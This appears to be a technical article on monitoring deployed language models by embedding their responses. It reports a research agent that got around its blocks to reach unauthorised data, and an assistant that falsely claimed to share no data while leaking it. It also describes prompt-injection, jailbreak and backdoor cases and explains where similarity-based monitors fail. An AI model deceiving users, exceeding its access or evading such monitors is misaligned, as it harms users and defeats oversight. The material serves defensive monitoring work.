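# Semantic embeddings of AI model outputs for detecting security incidents in deployed systems

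## Security incidents in deployed language models

Semantic monitoring of model outputs is a way to detect security incidents from the text a language model writes. Companies and public bodies run language models in chat assistants, coding tools and agents that read mail or place orders, and they need to know when someone has attacked a model or when it has begun to act outside its job. A monitoring system can use a separate embedding model to convert each response of the deployed model (the monitored model) into a response embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meaning get nearby vectors, so the system can flag responses that lie far from the usual ones or close to responses from a past incident. This works only for incidents that leave some trace in the text, and many do not.

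### The parts of an application, and who can see its outputs

A deployed language model is one of several components in an application. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace a typical request through eight stages. The user submits a prompt to a client program, which coordinates the other components. The client looks up the available tools and sends the model a combined prompt. The model, which may also draw on retrieved documents or stored memory of earlier sessions at this point, returns an intermediate response with a plan of tool calls, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. The client runs the tools, builds a final prompt from the results, and delivers the model's final response to the user.

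An agent is an application in which the model plans and acts with little human intervention. It can repeat the middle stages many times, so one session (the ordered prompts, responses and tool calls of a single conversation or task) may contain dozens of texts that the model wrote. The user reads only the last one, and a monitor that embeds only that response does not analyze the rest.

The model provider sees the prompts and responses that pass through its servers, but usually not what a customer's software does with a response. The company running the application sees its users, documents and tool results, but it cannot see the model's internals if it rents a closed model. An outside auditor sees what these two hand over, which may be little. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), citing earlier work, notes that developers, hosts and providers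 each hold partial information and that privacy commitments to business customers can block them from sharing it. Public incident reports also leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out.

People the customer doesn't know about can sometimes read their prompts. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, a team at the cybersecurity firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake credentials to AI services and found that resellers on one marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging features.

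Response embeddings have a practical advantage over activation monitoring because anyone who lawfully holds the response text can compute them. Activation monitoring uses the model's internal numerical states, so it requires access to the model itself.

### Incidents and abnormal use

A security incident is an event that compromises a system or its data, or any use or behaviour of the system that goes against its authorised purpose. This definition covers both categories that the US standards agency NIST proposes in *AI Incident Response*: attacks on the AI system, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. Abnormal use, by contrast, is use that departs from an established pattern, and it may be harmless.

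Use of a language model can be abnormal even when nothing has gone wrong. If a bank launches a new credit card, its support assistant might spend the week answering questions nobody had asked before, and its responses would have embeddings in a region of the vector space that was empty the week before.

TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* reports that the security company Check Point found a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker extract data through covert domain name lookups, and that OpenAI patched it on 20 February 2026. In Check Point's test, a custom "doctor" assistant assured the user that it shared no data while it was sending patient information to the attacker's server, according to Verkkouutiset's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava haavoittuvuus, tietoja voitiin siirtää ulos ilman lupaa*. Medical assistants normally give such assurances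 about privacy, so the embedding of this one would probably not look unusual.

Guidance for practitioners treats abnormal outputs as a warning sign. The draft requirements in *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection* include watching for departures from typical output patterns that could indicate an incident. According to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, standard security monitoring misses anomalous output patterns and unexpected behaviour after an update. This is a good reason to monitor outputs, but an unusual output is not necessarily an incident.

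### What each type of incident leaves in the response

A jailbreak causes the model to violate its safety policy. A successful one is easy to see because the response contains the forbidden text. A failed attempt leaves a refusal, and an account that collects forty refusals in an hour is worth investigating. Jailbreaks are harder to detect when the user spreads the request over several innocent-looking turns. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the conversation opens as a creative-writing game, moves on to how a master thief would describe an attack on a database, and ends with a request for a Python script to test one. Read alone, the script could pass for ordinary programming help.

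*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as getting the model or the application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. The attacker can do this without interacting with the model, by planting the instruction in a web page, email or document that the application later retrieves. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a product-review page containing hidden text, which claims that the user has authorised a tip and instructs the agent to call the payment tool immediately. If the agent complies, it sends the money but still gives the user a good summary, so the evidence is in the tool call. Other injections do show in the response, such as one that makes the assistant recite its confidential instructions.

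Embeddings can miss data leaks, even though the leaked data is often in the text. A vector that represents the meaning of a whole response may barely change when an HR assistant adds the chief executive's home address to an answer about benefits. Scanning for personal data is a more direct check. Other leaks do not alter the text at all. If a faulty cache gives one customer the project summary it stored for another, the response reads normally and only the recipient is wrong. The Dragos experiment also found signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers, where thieves took fake cloud keys from the prompts and tried some within hours. Monitoring responses could not have caught that theft. The experiment does not show that all providers leak, as Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* cautions.

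A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained or edited into a model. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a phrase or a pattern in a code comment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that a backdoored model can pass standard benchmarks. Only the triggered responses can show evidence of the backdoor, and there may be very few of them.

Replacement or tampering affects every user's traffic at once. For example, someone might swap the model file that the servers load or alter the system prompt in a running server's memory. Each response may look normal on its own, but the responses together may show drift, a change in their distribution over time. The model might refuse less often, or suddenly start recommending one software library to everyone. A close enough substitute may cause no measurable drift, but comparing the file's cryptographic hash with a trusted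 value would reveal the swap.

In model extraction, an attacker collects enough prompt-response pairs to train a copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone sending about 50,000 legal scenarios to a proprietary legal-advice model. Each response is a sound answer to a reasonable question, so any trace of the attack would be in the collection as a whole, such as the number of pairs or their narrow range of topics. An insider who downloads the model's weights leaves no trace in its responses.

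An account holder can misuse a model without exploiting any flaw in the system, by asking it for phishing emails or malware. The text often helps detect this misuse, but a phishing email and a genuine password notice can mean nearly the same thing, and the difference lies in who sends it to whom. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also observe that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

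Agents can also exceed their authority with no attacker involved. The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) quotes Mohammed Aboul-Magd of the technology firm SandboxAQ on a case involving the Australian government. He says a research agent got around its blocks and reached data it had no authority to access, and nobody noticed for months. His account describes the agent's actions but not its written output. An agent might mention such a workaround in an intermediate response, or it might leave it out of its summary, so that the only evidence is in the tool log. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore want operators to log tool arguments, retrieved document identifiers, user approvals and the model version alongside prompts and completions. The incident-response framework in CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* similarly covers tool executions and changes to memory.

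### Where Zhang and colleagues would use embeddings

The February 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues is useful beyond its examples because it names the signals to record for each threat. It is a position paper with no experiments, so its thresholds are illustrative and untested. Its fourteen categories cover threats that arise during deployment and come from the language model itself. They exclude backdoors planted in the original training but include those that arrive through a live update.

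Seven of the fourteen have a signal based on embeddings or semantic similarity. In the table, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Threat category | What the signal measures | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Prompts | A prompt far from past benign ones, or close to a high-risk group |
| Denial of service | Prompts | A surge of near-duplicates (similarity of 99% or more) that evade the cache |
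| Model drift | Prompts | Clusters of prompts moving away from a trusted reference set |
| Application misuse | Prompts | Rewordings of requests that the model already refused |
| Response manipulation | The model's hidden states | Steady movement during a session towards a restricted or biased cluster |
| Live data poisoning | Documents in the retrieval index | Drift or irregular clusters after an index update |
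| Memorisation leakage | Vectors that an embedding service returns to a client | Successive vectors with cosine similarity above 0.99 |

The remaining categories are prompt injection, live model poisoning, sensitive data leakage, cross-context disclosure, model theft, watermark removal and misinformation. The paper relies on other evidence for these, such as file hashes, access logs, text patterns and intent classifiers.

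None of the fourteen calls for an embedding of the generated response. Responses are instead checked with scans for personal data, searches for planted marker strings (canaries), watermark scores, and Self-BLEU, which measures word overlap among the responses one user receives. The closest proposal to semantic monitoring of outputs is to track whether responses drift from the system prompt's intended style, for example towards people-pleasing language, but Zhang and colleagues name no method for this. A response embedding might work, but that is an extrapolation from their paper. They neither test nor reject response embeddings, so the omission is not evidence that such embeddings fail.

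The embedding signal for response manipulation comes from the model's hidden states rather than its responses, and a company renting a closed model normally cannot read those states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem of limited access and call on cloud providers to expose limited monitoring interfaces.

### The lack of trusted methods

Rao and colleagues wrote their March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, then sorted statements from both into themes. The report puts attendance at over 250, although the figures it lists for the three workshops add up to 216. It records what practitioners and researchers think, and the team did not test any monitors for it.

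The report defines security monitoring as measuring where a system may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks and misuse. Participants complained that every kind of monitoring lacked trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools. Some did not know what to measure, and one was unsure what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly.

Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier in the report that is specific to security. A system might act differently when it can tell it is being monitored, and appear cooperative while pursuing something else. This is a serious worry for output monitoring, because text written to look cooperative would tend to have an embedding similar to that of genuinely cooperative text.

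### Measuring whether a monitor works

Three numbers measure how well a monitor separates incidents from harmless traffic. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 responses, 50 of which belong to real incidents.

| | Real incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real incidents that the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real incidents (40 of 135, or about 30%). Precision falls as incidents get rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

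Every response in a laboratory dataset is labelled, so all four inner cells are known. In a live system, staff can check the 135 alerts, but the 10 missed incidents are mixed in with 855 harmless responses, all unlabelled. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that correct labels after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable. A live deployment may therefore provide a decent estimate of precision but no trustworthy figure for recall.

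## How a response becomes a vector

An embedding model splits a response into tokens, computes a vector for each token, pools those vectors into a single vector and scales it to length one. The monitor compares only these final vectors, so it cannot detect a detail lost in producing them unless it also examines the text.

Converting a response into a vector takes little time. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) collected 40 responses from a model with a planted backdoor and embedded them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small separate model that turns each text into a vector of 384 numbers. In this laboratory setup, the monitored model took 450 milliseconds to generate a response and the embedding model took 8 milliseconds to convert it.

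### From text to one vector

Tokens are words or fragments of words. A tokeniser might split "The password is maple-4471" into "The", "password", "is", "maple", "-", "44" and "71". The embedding model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table it learned during training. At this stage "key" has the same vector in "press any key" as in "your API key".

The layers of the network then adjust each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens in the text, producing contextual token vectors. By the last layer, the two uses of "key" have different vectors because the text around them differs. A 200-token response has 200 of these vectors and a 300-token response has 300, so the monitor needs a way to reduce both sets to the same size.

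Pooling does this. The simplest method is to average the $n$ token vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Other embedding models take the highest value in each position across all the token vectors, or keep the vector of a single token. Microsoft's Harrier models keep only the last token's vector. This suits their decoder-only design, in which a token's vector is not affected by later tokens, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

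Normalisation divides the pooled vector by its length:

$$u = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert = \sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_m^2}$$

Normalising a vector sets its length to 1 and keeps its direction the same. Some systems also drop numbers from the end of the vector to save space, and they then have to normalise it again. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports little loss on its benchmarks when its vectors are cut to 256 numbers. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) similarly found that sensitivity to drift began to level off at around 256 numbers with older embedding models. They used news posts, online comments and food reviews written by people, so their result may not hold for model responses.

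### Measuring the distance between two responses

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between their endpoints:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}, \qquad d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Expanding the square gives $d^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - 2\,a \cdot b$. If both vectors have length 1, this becomes

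$$d(a,b)^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

For normalised vectors, a higher cosine similarity always means a shorter distance, so a monitor will find the same nearest neighbours whichever measure it uses to rank them.

Take three responses from a delivery company's assistant, with invented three-dimensional vectors:

- A, "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday": (4, 3, 0), which normalises to (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- B, "Expect the package on Tuesday": (6, 8, 0), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8, 0)
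- C, "I can't help you get into that account": (0, 3, 4), which normalises to (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The cosine of A and B is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| A and C | 0.36 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| B and C | 0.48 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The two delivery messages are close together and the refusal is far from both. B's original vector was twice as long as the other two, which made no difference after normalisation. In a real embedding, individual positions rarely have a meaning a person could name.

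### Why paraphrases end up close together

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) showed that pooling alone gives a poor measure of similarity when applied to the contextual token vectors of BERT, a language model from 2018. Across seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the cosines of averaged BERT vectors had a mean rank correlation of 54.81 with the human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement. Using only the vector of the marker at the start of the text gave 29.19. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 61.32.

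BERT could compare two sentences well if it processed them together, but this was too slow for a large collection. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs and 65 hours. Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT further so that it could embed each sentence separately, using about a million sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral. The correlation rose to 74.89 for the smaller of their two BERT models, and the search time fell from 65 hours to about five seconds. Response monitoring also depends on embedding texts separately, so that a system can embed each response once and compare the vector with thousands of stored ones.

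Embedding models now generally learn through contrastive training, which rewards them for placing related texts close together and unrelated texts further apart. One version, which Reimers and Gurevych used in part of their work, takes an anchor text $a$, a related text $p$ and an unrelated text $n$, and minimises the triplet loss:

$$L = \max\big(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \varepsilon,\; 0\big)$$

The loss is zero when the unrelated text is further from the anchor than the related one by at least the margin $\varepsilon$, which is set to 1. In the delivery example, A is the anchor, B is the related text and C is the unrelated one, so the loss is 0.28 − 1.13 + 1 = 0.15. Training would adjust the network to bring A and B closer together or move C further from A.

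Another common version compares the anchor with many texts at once:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(a,p)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(a,c_j)/\tau)}$$

The candidates $c_j$ are the related text and the unrelated texts, which are often the other texts in the same training batch. The loss is small only if the related text has a much higher cosine than every other candidate. The constant $\tau$ controls how heavily the loss penalises unrelated texts whose cosine is close to that of the related text. Paraphrases share few words, so a network trained on millions of such pairs can't rely on vocabulary alone.

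The training pairs determine which texts an embedding model treats as related. For one dataset, Reimers and Gurevych treated two sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article as related. "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988" was paired with "Arnold gained media attention in May 2012", although neither implies the other. A model trained on pairs like this will place texts about the same subject close together, whether or not they agree. Using random texts as unrelated examples doesn't correct this, because they almost never include a copy of the original text with one crucial word changed.

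### Current embedding models

The usual public ranking is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which combines scores on tasks such as search, clustering and sentence similarity. In spring 2026, Microsoft reported that Harrier-OSS-v1-27B ranked first on the multilingual version, averaging 74.3 over 131 tasks, compared with 72.3 for the previous best. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) reports that llama-embed-nemotron-8b was first on 21 October 2025, but The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* lists it third. NVIDIA claimed first place for Nemotron-3-Embed-8B on RTEB, which tests only multilingual search, with a score of 78.5 as of 16 July 2026. The developers reported these first-place results themselves, and the lead changes within months.

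The choice of embedding model matters for monitoring. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested anomaly detection on news, social media and scientific texts, and concluded that embedding quality largely determined how well it worked. But a leaderboard is a weak guide to quality on a particular company's responses. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) reports that rankings depend heavily on how a leaderboard combines its scores. In *MTEB-PT* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, one model ranked 49th out of 55, although it ranked third among the same 55 on the multilingual leaderboard. A security team would learn more by embedding a few hundred of its own responses, including some altered ones, and checking which pairs have similar vectors.

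### A leaked password in a long response

Suppose an IT assistant writes a 1,200-token guide to setting up an office printer, and around token 1,100 it includes the sentence "The administrator password is maple-4471". A monitor could handle this response in several ways.

Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and software often discards any text beyond it without warning. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the password sentence would be cut, and the vector would be the same as if the guide contained no leak. Current models accept far more text, but operators sometimes set lower limits to save time. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026), for instance, used 1,024 tokens for its main retrieval tests and up to 32,000 for tests of long documents. Published limits can also conflict, so the setting in the running software is the one to check. Microsoft's model page gives 32,768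 tokens for the largest Harrier model, for example, while The Decoder lists 131,072.

A long input limit prevents truncation but not dilution. The password sentence is perhaps ten tokens out of 1,200, so the pooled vector mostly represents printer setup. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest measurement of this effect. The researchers changed the meaning of one English sentence at a time and tested whether embedding models still scored the original text as more similar to a translation than the altered text was. When the altered sentence was in a paragraph, average accuracy was 15.4% lower than for single sentences in one collection and 16% lower in another. The texts were edited human writing, not model responses containing leaks, so a password could have a larger or smaller effect than these edits.

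Splitting the response into chunks makes the leak easier to find. With ten chunks of 120 tokens, the password falls in the last one. Suppose the first nine chunks all have the vector (1, 0, 0) and the password moves the tenth to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The tenth chunk then has a cosine of 0.6 with ordinary printer instructions, low enough that it might well trigger an alert.

If the monitor then averages the ten chunks into a single vector, the alert disappears. The average is (0.96, 0.08, 0), and its cosine with (1, 0, 0) is about 0.997. Keeping all ten vectors and scoring the response by its most unusual chunk would preserve the signal, but it would also make false alarms more likely. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless ten-chunk response would have about a 9.6% chance.

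The figure of 0.6 is a high estimate, because most of the tenth chunk is about printers. Smaller chunks would isolate the sentence better but remove context, and a boundary might fall between "password is" and "maple-4471" unless the chunks overlap. Even the vector of a perfectly placed chunk would mainly show that the text mentions an administrator password. "The administrator password is on the label" could have a similar vector, though it doesn't reveal the password. A scanner that looks for known secrets or password-like strings is a better check for this leak.

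### What the vector loses

The password example is one case of a wider problem. A small edit can reverse the meaning of a text while leaving most of its words in place, and a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines software checks that use cosine similarity to decide whether two texts still mean the same thing. One was a guard in a production agent system, designed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original. When Frias ran it on test instructions rather than live traffic, it caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. The guard raised an alarm only below 0.60, and no altered instruction scored lower than 0.832.

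Negation is the best-known weakness of embeddings. Most of the general-purpose embedding models tested in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) failed even a simple negation example. A small comparison in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) is closer to output monitoring because it included a language model's response. The correct answer was most similar to the model's conclusion and next most similar to the negated version of the correct answer.

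Other changes seem harder to detect than negation. Michail and colleagues found that embedding models consistently detected negation more easily than their other three edits, which swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or made a term more general ("penguin" to "bird"). Frias got the worst results with changed quantities and weakened obligations. In his first test set, every instruction that went from "must" to "should" stayed closer to its original than the faithful rewrites did to theirs. With changed quantities, the guard's score ranked an altered instruction as more drifted than a faithful rewrite only 16% of the time in one set and 7% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. Changed names are probably also hard to detect, since swapping one recipient for another leaves the rest of a sentence intact, but neither study measured that separately.

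Embeddings do appear to contain some information about such differences. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The test set had only ten pairs in each category and one annotator, but the result suggests that ranking two candidates is easier than applying a fixed cut-off, because a model can score a paraphrase slightly above a reversal while both score far above the cut-off.

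An embedding can also reflect a text's topic more than its point. Reimers and Gurevych tested their method on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where a high rating required similar claims and similar reasoning. After training on all three topics, their smaller model's correlation with human ratings was 74.13. It fell to 50.65 on a topic left out of training. A BERT model that processed both arguments together reached 57.23 on unseen topics, so embedding each text separately lowered the correlation. Intent is probably even harder to capture, since contrastive training doesn't necessarily separate a phishing email from a lesson on recognising one.

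Some embedding models place their vectors in a narrow region, so even unrelated texts have fairly high cosine similarities. If unrelated responses score around 0.7 and paraphrases around 0.9, the two differ by only about 0.2, and a pair that scores 0.75 may be unrelated. The differences that matter for security can be even smaller. In Frias's tests, the average gap between pairs that agreed and pairs that disagreed ranged from 0.0009 to 0.087.

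A threshold chosen for one embedding model is not safe to reuse with another. At a fixed threshold of 0.8, an answer-checking tool in Frias's study accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model and its settings. In 20% to 90% of cases, a tool for removing duplicate documents at a threshold of 0.95 discarded the document that disagreed. Even within a single embedding model, the best threshold shifted by a median of 0.26 depending on how much wording the texts shared. After changing the embedding model, an operator has to embed the baseline again and choose new thresholds.

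The same evidence is relevant to detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Comparing a response's embedding with a reference answer's can catch a response that is off topic, but is much less likely to catch a wrong dose, date or name in an otherwise correct answer. Frias tried replacing the guard's embedding model with the one that had looked best in the audit, and also tried adjusting the cosine for shared wording. The adjusted cosine reached 75% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered and faithful texts) on the data used to fit it, but 53% on separately written texts, barely better than guessing.

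### Code, tool calls and other languages

Embedding models can process program code as text, and many are now trained on it. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports leading results on 12 code-retrieval tasks in 15 programming languages. These tasks involve finding code that matches a query, such as a request for a function that sorts a list. That ability should help a monitor notice when a customer-service assistant starts writing network scanners. But the results are weak evidence that the monitor could spot one changed line that disables a certificate check, since the rest of the program would keep its meaning.

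The same problem is more severe for tool calls. Before embedding an agent's call to a payment tool, the monitor has to write the tool's name, the amount and the recipient as text, for example "send payment, amount 50, recipient Anna Berg". If the amount becomes 5,000 or the recipient becomes an attacker, only a token or two will differ, and the results for changed quantities suggest that the vector may hardly change. Ordinary rules can compare the amount with a limit and the recipient with an approved list. Embeddings are more useful for analysing the agent's written plan or noticing a type of tool call that has never appeared in similar sessions.

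Multilingual embedding models are meant to give a sentence and its translation nearby vectors, with uneven success. Michail and colleagues covered more than 275 languages and found that accuracy was higher for languages with more text online and lower for those whose words the tokeniser split into more pieces. On six written varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, the models typically scored 10% to 20% below their own averages. Larger models were not always better. LaBSE, a small model trained on difficult near-matches, averaged 0.879 across the three collections, where guessing would score 0.5, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model averaged 0.801.

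Weak alignment between languages could cause a monitor to raise false alarms or miss incidents. Harmless responses in a rare language might look abnormal because the embedding model represents that language poorly. A harmful response might also be embedded far from an English example of the same kind of incident. Separate baselines for each major language would reduce false alarms, provided there is enough normal traffic to build them.

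### Response embeddings and hidden states

The monitored model also computes vectors for every token as it generates a response. Activation monitoring uses these vectors, called hidden states. They can be confused with response embeddings because an embedding model also has hidden states, which are pooled to make the embedding. Many embedding models are also adapted language models. Xiao and Fan, for example, produced some of their embeddings with Llama and Mistral models, but those models were processing existing texts rather than generating monitored responses.

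A response embedding depends only on the response text and the embedding model. Two identical responses have the same embedding, whatever prompts or computation produced them. The false privacy assurance in Check Point's ChatGPT test would have the same embedding as an identical assurance that was true.

The monitored model's hidden states also depend on the prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents in its context. They could differ between those two assurances, but such a difference is not yet a reliable sign of deception. Even someone with full access to the model can't recreate the hidden states from the response alone, because running the saved text through the same model without its original prompt produces different states.

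## Logging, storing and choosing a baseline

A response embedding is hard to interpret without a record of where the response came from and a baseline to compare it with. The same vector can be ordinary relative to one baseline and very unusual relative to another.

### From capture to alert

A monitor first has to capture each prompt and response. Ayenson's *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows* (the title refers to building security in, not to vectors) describes a prototype from the software company Elastic that does this with a proxy, a program that relays messages between the application and the model. The proxy forwards the prompt, receives the response, runs security checks on both, writes them to a searchable log and returns the response. Developers only have to change the address the application sends its requests to. The prototype did not secure the proxy itself. A real deployment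 would have to, because anyone who controls the proxy can read every conversation. In a follow-up project, Elastic did not need a proxy because it collected the logs that Amazon's Bedrock model service already produces.

Next, a scanner redacts the response by replacing the customer's name and address with placeholders such as "[NAME]" and "[ADDRESS]", so that they don't end up in the vector. But redaction can also remove the evidence of a leak, because the redacted text would be identical if the assistant had given the customer someone else's address. The scanner should record what kind of data it removed, and a separate check can compare the address with the customer's own before the monitor discards the address. The company also has to redact the baseline in the same way, or the placeholders alone could make new responses look unusual.

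The embedding model then converts the redacted text into one vector, or into several if the monitor splits responses into chunks. The monitor stores the vectors with the time, account, application, model version, prompt and tools used. Hashing the account identifier lets analysts link one customer's responses without seeing who the customer is. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so a million responses a day would add about 4 gigabytes of vectors.

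Finally, the monitor compares the vector with a baseline to compute an anomaly score and raises an alert if the score crosses a threshold. The alert needs a link to the text and the rest of the session, because an analyst can't tell from a list of numbers what went wrong.

At this last step, Elastic's published rules match phrases, counts and scores from other tools, and do not use response embeddings. One rule flags a user who receives at least three responses in a day containing "I cannot provide any information about". Ayenson calls a similar phrase-matching rule "very brittle". Embeddings might recognise refusals worded differently, but neither project tested this. Monitoring methods often lack formal evaluation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 had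 no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated their approach or tool in live production.

### Before or after the user sees the response

Embedding is fast enough to run before the user sees a response. Zanbaghi and colleagues measured an embedding time of 8 milliseconds, less than 2% of the time the model needed to generate the text. The 8 milliseconds are for a small embedding model and don't include searching a large store of vectors. Ayenson gives no latency measurements for the proxy.

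Streaming is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Many assistants display words as the model generates them, but the application can't embed a complete response until the model finishes it, and by then the user has read most of it. The application can hold the whole response back, which makes the assistant feel slower, or embed each chunk as it is finished and stop the response if a chunk triggers an alert.

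A remote embedding service can also fail. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used commercial services to embed text. When a request to Mistral's service failed, their program waited 4 seconds before retrying, then 8, and eventually 120. Ten failures in a row could stall a batch for over ten minutes. That delay is tolerable in research but too long for a live chat, so a chat operator has to set a time limit and decide in advance whether to release unchecked responses when it passes.

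Checks on an agent often have to finish before it calls a tool. If an injected instruction makes an agent send money, a check on its final summary comes too late. Rules on the amount and recipient have to run before the payment tool does, and a quick comparison of the agent's written plan could run alongside them.

Other checks have to wait because they depend on many responses. These include tests for drift, searches for groups of related accounts, and one of Ayenson's rules, which flags any connection that sends more than 50 requests in an hour with more than ten distinct prompts.

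Most operators could afford to embed every response instead of a sample. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 price of $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens. At that price, embedding a million responses of 300 tokens each would cost $30.

### What the CoSAI framework recommends recording

The most detailed list of what to log comes from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The coalition, known as CoSAI, is an industry project that publishes security guidance. Its framework recommends logging all inputs and outputs, and names twelve fields that are useful for detecting incidents:

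- the time, the identity of the user or machine, and an identifier that links events in the same session
- the text of the prompt and of the response
- the model's name and version
- the number of tokens and the response time
- retrieved documents and tool calls
- the model's confidence score and measures of drift in its inputs or outputs

The framework also recommends keeping every version of the system prompt. According to its forensics section, investigators need the raw output because a model may not give the same response if they run the prompt again. The section advises operators to decide during system design how long to keep data, and warns that attackers may also target AI-based forensic tools.

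Keeping raw logs conflicts with redacting them. An operator could resolve this by using redacted text for everyday monitoring and storing the originals separately, encrypted, with access limited to a few authorised people and an early deletion date.

The framework recommends logging "embeddings" for investigations but doesn't specify which text they represent. Most of its other references to embeddings concern documents that an application retrieves, and it never mentions embeddings of model outputs. It also lists "semantic similarity checks" as a detection method and "semantic anomaly detection" as a protection for generated output. It doesn't explain how either would work, but response embeddings would fit both descriptions.

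A team that follows the framework would have the text to compute response embeddings later. It would still have to add fields such as the application's name, the embedding model's version, the chunk size and the redaction rules. Without these, it couldn't tell whether two stored vectors are comparable.

### Choosing what counts as normal

Suppose the delivery company runs its customer-service assistant and an internal coding tool on the same language model. An employee asks the customer-service assistant for a Python script that downloads the tracking pages of a thousand parcels, and it writes one that works. The table gives invented similarities between the script and four baselines.

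| Baseline | Closest earlier response | Cosine similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole service | A download script from the coding tool | 0.94 | Normal |
| The customer-service assistant | Steps for tracking a parcel online | 0.41 | Unusual |
| The employee's account | A script the coding tool wrote for her on Monday | 0.91 | Normal |
| Responses to similar prompts in the assistant | "I can only help with deliveries" | 0.22 | Unusual |

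The script is the same in every row. It is normal for the company and for this employee, but not for the assistant, which has always refused such requests. Someone may have found a jailbreak or altered the system prompt. Or the company may have expanded the assistant's job that morning, in which case this is only abnormal use.

A separate baseline for each application is usually the best starting point because it corresponds most closely to an authorised purpose. A single baseline for the whole service hides behaviour that is wrong for one application but common in another, and most of the vectors in that baseline come from the busiest application.

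Account baselines help detect stolen accounts. If a customer who has only tracked parcels suddenly receives hundreds of responses about refund rules, the change stands out from that account's history even if other customers ask about refunds every day. However, a new account has no history, and an attacker who opens one can choose what its history looks like.

### Separating unusual questions from unusual answers

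When the bank in the earlier example launches a credit card, its assistant gives answers that resemble nothing in its baseline, because customers are asking new questions. Conditioning on the prompt can avoid this kind of false alarm. The monitor embeds the prompt $p$ as well as the response, finds the $k$ most similar earlier prompts, and uses only the responses to those prompts as the baseline:

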